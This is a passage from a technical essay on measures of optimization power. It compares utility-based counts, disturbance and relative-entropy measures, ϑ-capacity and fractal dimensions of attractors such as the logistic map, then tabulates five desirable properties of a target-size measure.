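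The gain in expected utility is one minus the target's share of the cube, so it is close to 1 for every small target. Altair's early suggestion distinguishes between the targets, but it breaks the rule that adding a constant to every utility should not change the result. If we add 1 to every utility, its values for the fixed point and the Lorenz attractor both fall to about 1.

The utility-weighted count in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* is based on the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, with utility measured from the worst outcome. Here all of it comes from the target, so every target gets 0 bits. MacDermott objects that an imaginary outcome with a terrible utility and no chance of occurring could make this count arbitrarily low. In this case, adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 instead raises the Lorenz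 attractor's count from 0 to 9.4 bits, because every real outcome is now about equally far above the worst one. The objection still holds because the count depends on an outcome that cannot happen.

One reader commenting on *Optimisation Measures* asks why a score should follow utility at all, since robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it may earn less than a menial job but is surely harder. MacDermott argues that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization. Target size relates to difficulty rather than usefulness, which explains why most of the utility-based measures don't reflect it.

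Another comment quotes an essay that calls the default distribution "rather artificial". If a friend drives us to the airport, we can measure the friend's skill against a driver who turns at random. But our best prediction already includes the friend's competence. To get the random baseline, we have to ignore that fact while keeping everything else we know, which requires having already identified the friend as the agent. For an attractor, using the distribution of starting states as the default avoids this difficulty.

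### Necessary and wasted narrowing

Garrabrant's measure, which MacDermott and his co-author report, drops the condition about mixtures. It starts from disturbance, which is how far an action moves the world from its default, whatever the goal. The amount of optimization is the least disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good, and any disturbance beyond that counts as wasted.

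The post measures disturbance by the relative entropy of the default with respect to the new distribution. In that order, the disturbance is infinite for a system that always reaches a target smaller than the whole space, because the new distribution rules out states that the default allows. If the system misses 1% of the time, the disturbance is about log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits for any small target, so it depends on the system's reliability rather than the target's size.

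The post allows for other notions of disturbance, and reversing the order of the two distributions in the relative entropy gives a more useful result. If we measure disturbance by the relative entropy of the new distribution against the default, the least disturbance that puts a system inside a target of share w is −log₂ w, which a uniform distribution over the target achieves. As we saw for the logistic map, the relative entropy of a natural measure on that target is this amount plus a term for how unevenly the system visits the target.

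The first of these is the narrowing the goal requires, and it equals the count for the set. The second is unnecessary if the goal does not distinguish between states in the target. For such a goal, the logistic map at r = 4 has 0 bits of required narrowing and 0.35 bits of unnecessary narrowing, while the baker's map has 5 bits required and 2.7 bits unnecessary.

The count for the set is the right one when someone specifies the target in advance and is indifferent among its states. If we have to infer the target from behaviour, we can use the natural measure to choose the states and then count those states equally. Farmer and colleagues' ϑ-capacity does this by taking the smallest set of boxes that holds a fraction ϑ of the visits. For the coin-tossing rule, this excludes the 0.1% of steps at or below 0.82, and the count is at least 2.5 bits. For the logistic map, leaving out the rarest 1%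 of visits removes a stretch around the middle that makes up 1.6% of the interval, and the count is 0.02 bits, close to the 0 bits for the set.

This compromise still needs a natural measure, and ϑ must be close to 1. At ϑ = 0.5, the smallest set in the logistic map covers only 29% of the interval and so scores 1.8 bits, although the system spends half its time outside that set.

### Five properties

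Five properties seem desirable in a measure of how small a target is. It should be finite and defined for every attractor. Neither smooth changes of coordinates nor dummy variables should affect it. It should also rank a point as smaller than a cycle and a cycle as smaller than a chaotic set.

| Measure | Finite | Same in smooth coordinates | Unaffected by dummy variables | Defined for every attractor | Ranks point, cycle, chaotic set |
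|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits from volume | no, for most | only if 0 or infinite | no | yes | no |
| Box-counting dimension D0 | yes | yes | yes | nearly | in continuous time |
| Information dimension D1 | yes | yes | yes | no | in continuous time, with an SRB measure |
| Bits for the set at fixed ε | yes | to within a fixed amount | no | yes | if ε is small enough |
| Relative entropy at fixed ε | yes | to within a fixed amount | no | no | if ε is small enough |
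| Contraction rate | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Several entries need qualifying. D0 is "nearly" always defined because some sets have only an upper and a lower box-counting dimension. Both dimensions rank a point below a cycle only in continuous time, where a cycle is a closed loop. In a map, a cycle is a finite set of points, so its dimension is 0, like a single point's. A dummy variable that only resets leaves both dimensions unchanged, but one that keeps a record of the system can raise them. The contraction rate is finite unless a dummy variable resets to zero in one step, which destroys all volume at once. Where the rate varies from state to state, it is defined only if its long-run average converges.

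No measure in the table has all five properties, and no count of narrowing can. If a rule resets all three variables of a system to zero at every step, the count for its target is 30 bits at ε = 2^−10. Each variable is a dummy variable, so we can remove one and then another, and the count falls to 20 bits and then to 10. A measure that dummy variables do not affect must give the same value at all three stages, so it cannot count how much the system narrows its state. D0 and D1 do not change when we remove the variables, because they describe how much freedom the target leaves, which is zero throughout.

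D0 ranks above D1 in the table because it does not require a natural measure, but D1 is more practical for large systems.
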